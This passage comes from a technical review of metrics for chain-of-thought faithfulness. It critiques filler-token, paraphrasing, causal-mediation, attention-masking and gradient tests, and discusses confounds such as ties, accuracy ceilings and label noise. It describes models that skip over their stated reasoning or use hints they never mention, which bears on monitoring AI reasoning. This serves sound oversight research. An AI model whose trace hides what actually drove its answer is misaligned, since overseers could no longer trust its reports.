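*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* reports that a second study with constructed cases, *Faithfulness metrics don't measure faithfulness* (Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva, 2026), found below-chance AUROCs for perturbation metrics.

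### Ties count as failures

Two other metrics, designed for explanations written after the answer, scored close to zero in the main experiments. Simulatability measures whether an explanation helps another model predict the answer, and its highest diagnosticity was 0.077. The counterfactual-edit test inserts a word into the question and checks whether the explanation mentions it. It scored 0.000 on all four tasks with both models.

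These scores are far below the guessing baseline of 0.5 mostly because the benchmark counts ties as failures. Both metrics give only a few possible values, so the two explanations in a pair often get the same score. A baseline of 0.5 is the wrong comparison for a metric that ties most of the time.

The same rule also affects the preprint's conclusion that continuous metrics are more diagnostic than binary ones. On fact-checking with Qwen, filler tokens scored 0.008 when the metric recorded only whether the answer changed, and 0.824 when it recorded the change in probability. If the binary scores tied in 99% of pairs, giving half credit for each tie, as AUROC does, would raise 0.008 to about 0.5. The continuous version would still be better on this task, but by much less than the published gap. On the multi-hop task, the continuous versions of the same four metrics scored between 0.44 and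 0.515, so removing the ties there produced metrics no better than guessing.

### Two incompatible citations

Later papers cite Zaman and Srivastava's work for nearly opposite conclusions. Wang and colleagues write that they chose filler tokens and early answering as their main metrics for CASE because Zaman and Srivastava had shown them to be among the most reliable. Angdembay and colleagues cite the same work for the finding that prominent metrics often fail to beat random baselines.

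The disagreement comes partly from a change between versions. The preprint's abstract reports that all the tested metrics often fail to beat a random baseline, which matches Angdembay and colleagues' summary. The published abstract instead reports that performance varies across tasks and models, with filler tokens best overall. Both could be true, since the best metric overall can still often fail to beat the baseline.

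The preprint's scores don't support the recommendation to use these two metrics. Early answering and filler tokens have the lowest averages in the table above, and their high scores come from one model on one task. Even for that task, the scores depend on details of the experiment, as the preprint's additional results on fact-checking show:

| Fact-checking test | Early answering | Filler tokens | Adding mistakes | Paraphrasing |
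|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, main experiment | 0.752 | 0.824 | 0.493 | 0.561 |
| Same model, parameters edited with MEMIT | 0.484 | 0.459 | 0.468 | 0.478 |
| Same model, explanations written by the model | 0.504 | 0.475 | 0.478 | 0.565 |
| Instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | – | 0.299 | 0.243 | 0.509 |
| Instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-72B | – | 0.442 | 0.310 | 0.754 |

The filler-tokens metric scored below 0.5 when the experimenters changed the editing method, the source of the explanations or the version of the model. On the instruction-tuned models, which are closer to those people use, it scored below 0.5 in eleven of the twelve combinations of three model sizes and four tasks. Even a correct overall ranking is therefore weak support for using the metric on a new model.

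This also matters for *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, in which the same two researchers used filler tokens to argue that traces can be faithful without mentioning a hint. They report that other metrics judged many of the traces the hint test had flagged as unfaithful to be faithful, more than half in some models. But the diagnosticity scores give little independent reason to think that filler tokens measure faithfulness.

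### What filler tokens compare

The filler-token scores could easily vary this much because of how the test works. After the experimenters replace an explanation with dots, the model has only the question, the edited fact and the dots. This text is nearly the same for both explanations in a pair, differing only in the number of dots, so the metric depends on how far each explanation had moved the answer from that shared starting point.

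Suppose the first version of the model, in which Rihanna is a researcher, gives "no" a probability of 0.80 without an explanation. The faithful explanation repeats what the prompt states and raises that probability to 0.85. The unfaithful one, that she is a lawyer, adds a second reason for the same answer and raises it to 0.95. The changes are 0.05 and 0.15, so the unfaithful explanation scores higher. It would also score higher if it lowered the probability to 0.70, because the metric measures only the size of the change.

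This is the over-determination problem from the previous section. The model can take the researcher fact from the prompt, so it depends little on an explanation that repeats it. Zaman and Srivastava suggest another cause for some of the variation between models. A truncated explanation may be an incomplete or meaningless sentence, so the change in probability may partly reflect the model's sensitivity to odd input.

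Paraphrasing's better scores may have a similar cause. It rewards small changes, while filler tokens reward large ones. In object counting with the instruction-tuned Qwen models, the scores were nearly mirror images:

| Model size | Filler tokens | Paraphrasing | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.330 | 0.741 | 1.07 |
| 32 billion | 0.195 | 0.847 | 1.04 |
| 72 billion | 0.084 | 0.936 | 1.02 |

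One would expect this pattern if the model's answer were more stable when the explanation agrees with the facts in its prompt. Almost any edit would then move the probability less for the faithful explanation, so filler tokens would rank the pair wrongly and paraphrasing would rank it correctly. Paraphrasing was originally meant to detect encoded reasoning, but it would succeed here without doing so. On fact-checking, however, the sums range from 0.81 to 1.20, so stability cannot fully account for the results. Nobody has tested the stability account directly, but the pattern resembles the inversion of the step-removal score on human-labelled traces.

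### Whether an edit settles the truth

Causal Diagnosticity assumes that the experimenters know why the edited model gave its answer. But an edit changes, at most, the facts stored in the model, and the model may not use those facts. In the analogy task, a model could choose France over Tonga because it associates the word "Paris" with France, without using the fact that Paris is a city in France or that it is the capital. Then neither explanation describes how the model reached its answer, and the label "faithful" only means that an explanation doesn't contradict the edit.

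Zaman and Srivastava tested the edits by comparing the perplexity of the explanations in each pair. Perplexity measures how improbable a piece of text is under a model. If an edit has worked, the faithful explanation should usually have the lower perplexity. This was true of nearly all pairs in fact-checking, but of fewer than half in the analogy task. Zaman and Srivastava suspect the analogy edits failed because they contradicted widely known facts.

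Passing this check is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the prompt already includes the statement that Rihanna is a researcher. Repeating those words makes them more probable, whether or not the model uses them to answer. Failing the check doesn't prove that a label is wrong, because the sentence about capitals might be more natural. Still, perplexity picked out the intended explanation on fact-checking far more reliably than any of the metrics did, so the metrics often missed a difference that was already visible in the model's probabilities.

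Incorrect labels can hide a good metric. Suppose that a share δ of the labels are reversed, and that the metric ranks those pairs as accurately as the others. Then D′ = 1 − D in the earlier formula, and

measured diagnosticity − 0.5 = (1 − 2δ)(D − 0.5).

A metric with a true diagnosticity of 0.8 would score 0.74 if 10% of the labels were reversed, and 0.5, or chance, if half were. If more than half were reversed, a good metric would score below chance. The highest score in the preprint's main results, CC-SHAP's 0.939 with Gemma, comes from the analogy task, where the edits were least reliable. CC-SHAP scored 0.318 on the same task with Qwen. It is unclear whether either score reflects the metric or the labels.

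Editing the parameters avoids leaving the new fact in the prompt, but it introduces other problems. MEMIT requires each fact to have a subject, a relation and an object, so Zaman and Srivastava could not use it for the multi-hop task. An edited fact also has to carry over to new wordings and to conclusions that depend on it. They did not test this separately, and they list that as a limitation.

### Explanations that the model did not write

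The explanations in the main experiments were short and stated the edited fact explicitly, for instance that Joe Biden is a researcher and not the president. A model's own trace may digress, omit the relevant fact or mention it only in passing. The experimenters' text is also off-policy, which can change how a model responds to it.

When Qwen wrote the explanations itself, in up to 100 tokens, scores were generally lower. Zaman and Srivastava found that its explanations for the analogy and counting tasks often did not mention the edit. These omissions make the labels doubtful as well as lowering the scores. If neither explanation mentions the fact that distinguishes the two versions of the model, there is no reason to call one more faithful than the other, and even a good metric would do no better than chance. It is therefore hard to get clear labels on natural text, although experimenters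 can get them on artificial text.

They defend the artificial explanations by noting that the two sets of scores correlate strongly across metrics, from 0.90 on fact-checking to 0.99 on the multi-hop task. But each correlation covers only eight scores, and two of them, simulatability and counterfactual edits, are near zero in both sets because of ties, which is enough to produce a high correlation. Without those two, the correlation calculated from the published scores is −0.40 on fact-checking, 0.15 on object counting and 0.13 on the multi-hop task. It stays high only on the analogy task, at 0.84. Correlations based on six scores are very imprecise, but these give little evidence that results on artificial explanations predict results on a model's own.

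### Accuracy and difficulty in constructed labels

Both explanations in a Causal Diagnosticity pair lead to the same answer, so a metric can't succeed by detecting wrong answers. This is a clear advantage over the human labels in FaithCoT-Bench. But the truth of the explanation can still confound the test. In the counting task, one version of the model keeps the real categories and the other has altered ones. For the version with the real categories, the faithful explanation is also the true one, so a metric that responded only to factual truth would pass.

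Cases built from hints are more open to confounds, because the hint traces of Angdembay and colleagues tend to come from harder problems than their comparison traces. They measured this link between label and difficulty with linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. Probes that received only the question, without the reasoning, separated the two groups with AUROCs of 0.646 for Llama and 0.664 for Qwen. A faithfulness metric could therefore do better than chance on this set by tracking how hard the questions are.

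Their other construction avoids this problem. A model either solved a math problem step by step or received the correct answer with an instruction to write convincing reasoning for it. The experimenters kept the solved version only when it was correct, so both traces ended in the same answer to the same problem. However, the label on the second trace is doubtful. A model that has been given the answer doesn't need to derive it honestly, but it could still do so, because it has just shown that it can solve the problem.

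Angdembay and colleagues checked whether either construction resembles what human annotators call unfaithful. They trained probes on the constructed traces and tested them on FaithCoT-Bench. Probes could recognise the instructed justifications in all seven models they tried. But on human-labelled traces, probes trained on Llama's justifications had an average AUROC of 0.431 when the answer was wrong and 0.557 when it was correct, neither significantly different from chance. Probes trained on Llama's hint traces did somewhat better on wrong answers, averaging 0.616, while those trained on Qwen's hint traces averaged 0.484.

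Difficulty probably doesn't explain the Llama result, because the probe that received only the question did not transfer. The result is still strange, since every hint trace ended in a correct answer, yet the probes transferred to human-labelled traces with wrong answers. Because the instructed justifications failed, Angdembay and colleagues warn against using them to build or evaluate detectors. The human labels are also uncertain, so a failure to transfer doesn't by itself show which set of labels is wrong.

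## Experimental designs that remove some of the confounds

An experimenter can sometimes predict how one edit should change the answer, even when it is hard to establish whether the whole trace is faithful. An answer that changes to the predicted value is better evidence than one that merely changes. Other designs vary the question and the reasoning separately, block part of the model's computation, or compare equally accurate models.

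### Edits with a predicted answer

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk et al., 2026) uses tasks in which a fixed rule turns the model's intermediate work into the answer. In RiceChem, a model grades chemistry students by marking each item on a checklist true or false, and the grade is the number of true items. For one student's answer about silicon, Qwen3-8B marked seven of the eight items true and gave a grade of 7. The experimenters changed one true item to false, left the student's answer alone and asked for the grade again. The model gave a 6, the only grade that fit the edited checklist.

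CRUXEval uses short computer programs. One example program adds 1 to its input and doubles the result, so an input of 3 gives an intermediate value of 4 and an output of 8. If the experimenters change the 4 to a 7, the output should be 14. In AVeriTeC, the model answers yes-or-no questions about a claim and then declares the claim supported or refuted. In TabFact, the model writes a query that checks a statement against a table.

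Let m be the model's intermediate work, r(m) the answer that the rule derives from it, and y the model's own answer. An asterisk marks the values after the edit. Over N items,

in-distribution faithfulness = (1/N) · Σ 1[r(m) = y]

strong faithfulness = (1/N) · Σ 1[r(m) = y and r(m\*) = y\*].

The gap between the two is the share of items on which the model's answer agreed with its own work but not with the edited version. The table averages the published scores of all twelve models, which range from 1.7 billion to 235 billion parameters. The gaps come from unrounded averages.

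| Dataset | Agrees before the edit | Agrees after the edit | Agrees both times | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 63% | 58% | 46% | 18 points |
| AVeriTeC | 70% | 55% | 46% | 24 points |
| TabFact | 29% | 48% | 22% | 7 points |
| CRUXEval | 46% | 30% | 23% | 24 points |

Requiring a specific answer removes much of the noise from the count. If an odd edit merely confuses the model, it is unlikely to answer 14. High accuracy doesn't impose a ceiling either, because the expected answer differs from the original one. These advantages are weaker on AVeriTeC and TabFact, which have only two possible answers, so any changed answer is the expected one. If a model chose its verdicts by coin flip, they would match its own work 50% of the time and match both times 25% of the time. That gap of 25 points would be about the same as the average on AVeriTeC.

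The gap also can't exceed the in-distribution score, so inconsistent models get small gaps. Llama-3.2 3B has a gap of zero on TabFact because its answers never agreed with its queries, even before the edit. Dividing the strong faithfulness score by the in-distribution score avoids this problem. Of the answers that agreed before the edit, about 75% also agreed afterwards on TabFact and 72% on RiceChem, so the two datasets differ much less on this measure than in their gaps. On CRUXEval, the share was 49%.

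A model might try to follow the edited work but misapply the rule. To check this, Somov and colleagues had models pass their intermediate work to a tool that applied the rule. In most cases the gap fell below three points, and they conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness came from difficulty in applying the rule. On CRUXEval, however, they interpret the same improvement as evidence that capable models had been bypassing the trace and calculating the output from the program. The tool test can't separate these explanations, because it only requires the model to copy the edited work into a request, which even a model that would otherwise have ignored that work can do.

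Bypassing seems likely on CRUXEval. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, had the highest accuracy there (71%), but only 17% of its answers followed the edited trace. The program was still in the prompt, so a model that answered 8 instead of 14 would have been right about the program. That answer is scored as unfaithful, just as correcting an error is in the planted-mistake test.

When the edited work contradicts the prompt, it may also be unclear which one the model should follow. Somov and colleagues told models that someone might have altered the work and that they should follow it anyway. The strongest version of this instruction raised strong faithfulness on AVeriTeC from 50% to 76% for Qwen3-32B and from 59% to 75% for Llama-3.1 70B. It lowered the score from 31% to 21% for Qwen3-8B and hardly affected Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-235B on CRUXEval. So for some models, part of the gap reflects a reasonable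 reading of an ambiguous prompt.

Somov and colleagues also found that models followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one. But they made corrections only where the model had been wrong and introduced errors only where it had been right, so the corrected items were probably harder. Testing both kinds of edit on items of equal difficulty would show whether the direction of the edit matters.

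A model that follows every edit might still have picked a grade first and filled in the original checklist to match. The design only tests how the model uses a checklist it is given, which is what matters to a teacher who wants to override one item.

### Changing the reasoning and the question separately

Few tasks have a rule that connects the reasoning to the answer. Causal mediation analysis needs no such rule, because it only asks how much of the question's influence on the answer passes through the reasoning. Paul, West and colleagues used two measures of this kind in *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024), and Wang and colleagues adopted them to evaluate CASE. Write y(q, t) for the model's answer to question q with trace t. A language model writes an altered trace t′, which argues for another answer, and an altered question q′. Over M items,

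controlled indirect effect (CIE) = (1/M) · Σ 1[y(q, t′) ≠ y(q, t)]

controlled direct effect (CDE) = (1/M) · Σ 1[y(q′, t) ≠ y(q, t)].

Suppose the question is whether a copper spoon conducts electricity. For the CIE, the experimenter keeps the question and supplies reasoning that concludes it does not. For the CDE, the experimenter might keep the reasoning about copper and ask about a wooden spoon. Wang and colleagues read a high CIE and a low CDE as signs of faithfulness. Their results for Llama-3.1-8B before any extra training show how differently the measures behave:

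| Task | Accuracy | Answers changed by dots | CIE | CDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 92.2% | 4.2% | 96.2% | 35.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 86.2% | 13.6% | 97.2% | 32.4% |
| StrategyQA | 60.8% | 70.8% | 61.2% | 38.2% |
| LogiQA | 45.0% | 39.6% | 94.6% | 10.4% |

On ARC-Easy, replacing the trace with dots changed 21 of 500 answers, and replacing it with an argument for a different answer changed 481. The model rarely needed its reasoning to reach the same answer on these questions, but it followed almost any reasoning it was given. The CIE isn't subject to the accuracy ceiling on deletion because it supplies a reason to answer differently.

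A weakness of the CIE is that nearly every model does well on it. All three untrained models scored at least 94.6% on LogiQA, so the metric can barely distinguish between them. If the altered trace states its conclusion, a model can also score well by copying the last sentence. A high CIE therefore shows that the text can control the answer, but not that the model used the steps.

Accuracy may still confound the CDE. A model that can answer the altered question directly has good reason to ignore a trace about something else, and the measure penalizes the model for doing so. Across the three multiple-choice tasks, Llama and Qwen3-8B both had a higher CDE where their accuracy was higher. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B did not follow this pattern, with a CDE of about 41% to 43% on all three.

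CASE tries to change these scores by changing the model. Its training data pair the same question with different traces and answers, add misleading hints to questions while keeping the trace and answer, and leave out the question altogether. After training, it also blocks attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, from the answer to the question. The answer can still draw on the trace and, in multiple-choice tasks, on the options. Wang and colleagues tested the two parts separately with Llama on ARC-Easy:

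| Version | Accuracy | Answers changed by dots | CIE | CDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.2% | 4.2% | 96.2% | 35.8% |
| Training only | 94.6% | 7.8% | 99.4% | 23.0% |
| Blocked attention only | 93.4% | 61.0% | 96.8% | 1.8% |
| Both | 94.4% | 63.6% | 97.6% | 0.2% |

Blocking attention to the question accounts for nearly all of the rise in the filler-token score, and it would produce a similar rise in any model. When the model cannot attend to the question and dots replace its trace, it has little information besides the answer options. A random guess among four options would differ from the original answer about three-quarters of the time. The block removes the accuracy ceiling by making the model unable to answer without its trace.

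Blocking attention changes how the model produces its answer, which may be useful to someone who wants the answer to depend on the trace. But it doesn't by itself change how the model writes the trace, so the trace could still omit a hint that shaped the reasoning. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the internal states at the trace's positions retain information about the question. A model could reach an answer while writing its first sentence, store it in those states and retrieve it at the end.

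They compared this with a stricter method that deletes the question and has the trained model answer from the text of its trace alone. The filler-token score was only 37.4% on ARC-Easy with this method, and the CDE was 20.2%. It is unclear why changing a question would alter a fifth of the answers when the question is no longer in the model's input. Repeating the test with an unchanged question would show whether this is noise.

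Results on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, give another reason to check for noise. As Wang and colleagues hid more of the question from Llama at the answering stage, the share of answers changed by dots rose from 32.6% to 95.0%, which they interpret as greater reliance on the trace. But the CDE, which they interpret as reliance on the question, also rose, from 22.6% to 65.0%. Unstable answers raise both scores, and Wang and colleagues explain that the model may lack the information to identify which statement it should judge true or false.

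The original Qwen3-8B has an even stranger result on this task. Dots changed 92.6% of its answers, and it was 74.0% accurate with its trace. If every answer was a valid yes or no, its accuracy with dots would be between 18.6% and 33.4%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Either the dots made the model systematically choose the wrong answer, or many of its outputs were not valid answers and counted as changes. Neither would be good evidence that the model had relied on its reasoning. Accuracy with dots would have revealed this problem, but the published results give only accuracy with a trace.

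### Comparing answers under different attention masks

Blocking attention can also serve as a measurement. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* compares a model's usual distribution over answers with the distributions it produces when the answer can't draw on the prompt or can't draw on the trace. With P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer, the measures are

KL-DE = D_KL[p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | C)]

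KL-Nec = D_KL[p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P)].

KL-DE measures the direct effect and should be low if the trace contains what the model needs from the prompt. KL-Nec measures necessity and should be high if the answer depends on the trace. Neither measure requires writing a false step or an altered question, so both avoid off-policy text. They also detect shifts in probability that leave the top answer unchanged.

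But the size of the divergence depends heavily on the model's confidence. Suppose a model gives one of two options a probability of 0.99, and blocking the trace reverses the two probabilities. KL-Nec is then about 4.5. If the initial probability is 0.9999 instead, KL-Nec is about 9.2. The model switches options in both cases, but the score doubles. This is one way scores can become unreliable for very confident models, as the paper found for KL-DE in code repair.

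The paper's gradient measures compare the answer's sensitivity to the prompt with its sensitivity to the trace. If gₜ is the size of the gradient at token t,

Grad-DE = Σ gₜ over the prompt / Σ gₜ over all tokens

Grad-Nec = Σ gₜ over the trace / Σ gₜ over all tokens.

To check the measures, the researchers added hints to questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems, and kept the cases where the hint changed the answer. Four language models judged whether each trace acknowledged the hint's influence. By this standard, 89.4% of Qwen3-8B's traces were faithful, compared with 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. A good measure should therefore rank Qwen3-8B higher.

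Both gradient measures ranked the two models in the expected order, as did an entropy measure of how uncertain a separate model remains about the answer after reading only the trace. KL-Nec reversed this order, and the difference was statistically significant. The researchers report that only the entropy and gradient measures recovered the expected order, which implies that KL-DE also failed, though they discuss only KL-Nec's reversal.

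Over-determination could explain why KL-Nec failed. The test included only questions on which the hint had changed the answer. When the model can't use its trace, the hint is still in the prompt and may lead it to the same answer. KL-Nec would then be low even if the model had openly discussed the hint in its trace. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

The gradient measures' success is limited evidence for them. With only two models, a measure unrelated to faithfulness has an even chance of ranking them correctly, and testing more questions doesn't change that. The two gradient measures also aren't independent. They sum to 1 minus the share belonging to the answer's own tokens, so when one falls, the other usually rises.

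Trace length can also affect Grad-Nec scores. If every token had the same gradient, a 200-token prompt followed by an 800-token trace would give a Grad-Nec of 0.8, ignoring the few answer tokens. With an 1,800-token trace, it would be 0.9. A model could therefore appear more faithful by writing more. Comparing traces of similar length, or reporting the average gradient per token, would help rule this out.

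A more targeted test in the same paper changes the value of a hint in the prompt, then changes the same value in the trace, and compares the effects. If K_C is the shift in the answer distribution after the change in the trace and K_P the shift after the change in the prompt, the score is

(K_C − K_P) / (K_C + K_P).

The score runs from −1, where only the prompt matters, to 1, where only the trace does. The test changes the same piece of information in the prompt and in the trace, so the comparison is fairer than one between a deleted trace and a rewritten question. In experiments with a small model trained on arithmetic problems with hints that were right 75% of the time, the score became increasingly negative under ordinary reinforcement learning, so the model was taking the hint directly from the prompt. A training method called CoT Gradient, in which only the trace positions contribute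 directly to parameter updates, kept the score near or above zero. The test requires the hint's value to appear in the trace, so it can't assess traces that leave the hint out.

The same training method also improved the gradient measures on competition mathematics, where the training problems had no hints. In later tests with wrong hints added to the problems, the model followed the hints about as often as a model with ordinary training, but mentioned them more often.

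### Comparing at matched accuracy

Counts of changed answers are hard to compare between two models with different accuracies. One remedy is to select the questions that a model gets wrong without a chain of thought. Its accuracy without a chain of thought is then zero on those questions, so that accuracy no longer limits how many answers can change. Every question the model gets right with a chain of thought is a changed answer.

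Bentham and colleagues' results show how much an overall rate can hide. In one of their runs on ARC-Easy, Llama 2 70B was 92.35% accurate without a chain of thought and 91.80% accurate with one, and 8.1% of its answers changed. When an answer changes, at least one of the two versions must be wrong, so the share of changed answers could not have exceeded the sum of the two error rates, 15.9%.

If no question were wrong in both conditions, 1,585 answers would change. The actual number is 775 lower. A question that is wrong both times lowers the total by two if the wrong answers match and by one if they differ, so at least 388 questions must be wrong both times. The model gets 820 questions wrong with a trace, so it can get at most 432 of those right without one.

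The model therefore changed at most 4.7% of the answers that were right without a trace, and at least 49% of those that were wrong. The trace mattered for about half or more of the questions that the model couldn't answer directly, unless many of those answers would have changed anyway. The 8.1% alone could suggest that the trace hardly mattered.

That last possibility is a serious one, because some of the selected questions are just unlucky draws. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly without a trace. It fails about 40 of them, and a second attempt, still without a trace, would get about 24 of those right. A trace that contributed nothing would appear to repair 60% of the failures. The experimenter should use one run to select the questions and a second run without a trace as the baseline:

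repair due to the trace = P(right with trace | first run wrong) − P(right in second run without trace | first run wrong).

Selection also limits the conclusion to questions that the model finds hard, and says nothing about the traces it writes for easy ones.

To compare two models, an experimenter can choose questions or training stages at which the models have the same accuracy with a trace and the same accuracy without one, since each affects the ceiling. A model whose accuracy varies more between questions also agrees with itself more often by chance, so matching the averages is not enough. The experimenter can avoid this problem by asking each question many times without a trace, grouping questions by how often each model succeeds, and comparing change rates within each group. This removes most of the effect of difficulty, but it doesn't show whether an unchanged answer came with an accurate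 trace. Two models with very different accuracy may also have few groups in common.

When matching is impractical, a researcher can at least report where the change rate falls in its possible range. For Llama 2 70B, the two accuracies allow a change rate from 0.55% to 15.9%, so the observed 8.1% is close to the middle. With four options, 15.0% of answers would change if the two sets were unrelated, which gives a kappa of 0.46. A researcher can't tell from the two accuracies how much of the 8.1% is sampling noise. If two freshly sampled traces led to different answers on 6% of the questions, removing the trace would add only about two points, compared with about seven if they did so on 1%.

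### What to report beside a change rate

A reader needs a few more numbers to interpret a change rate, and most of them cost little to collect:

- Accuracy before and after the edit. These two figures give the ceiling and the agreement expected by chance. The paper should also give the share of outputs that were not valid answers, which may be the cause of the odd filler-token scores on StrategyQA.
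- The change rate when the experimenter repeats the procedure without making an edit. If the model writes a new continuation after a planted mistake, it should also write one from the same position in the unedited trace.
- Results with shuffled options, in the same order before and after the edit. A separate run that shuffles the options without editing the trace measures letter bias.
- Who or what wrote the inserted text, and how likely the tested model was to write it. For an insertion of n tokens, the average log-probability is (1/n) · Σ log p(tokenᵢ | everything before it). Researchers can compare this with the same figure for sentences that the model itself produces at that point. Since likely wording alone did not make inserted sentences as effective as resampled ones in the blackmail experiments, a paper should also report the result with a resampled replacement where it can.
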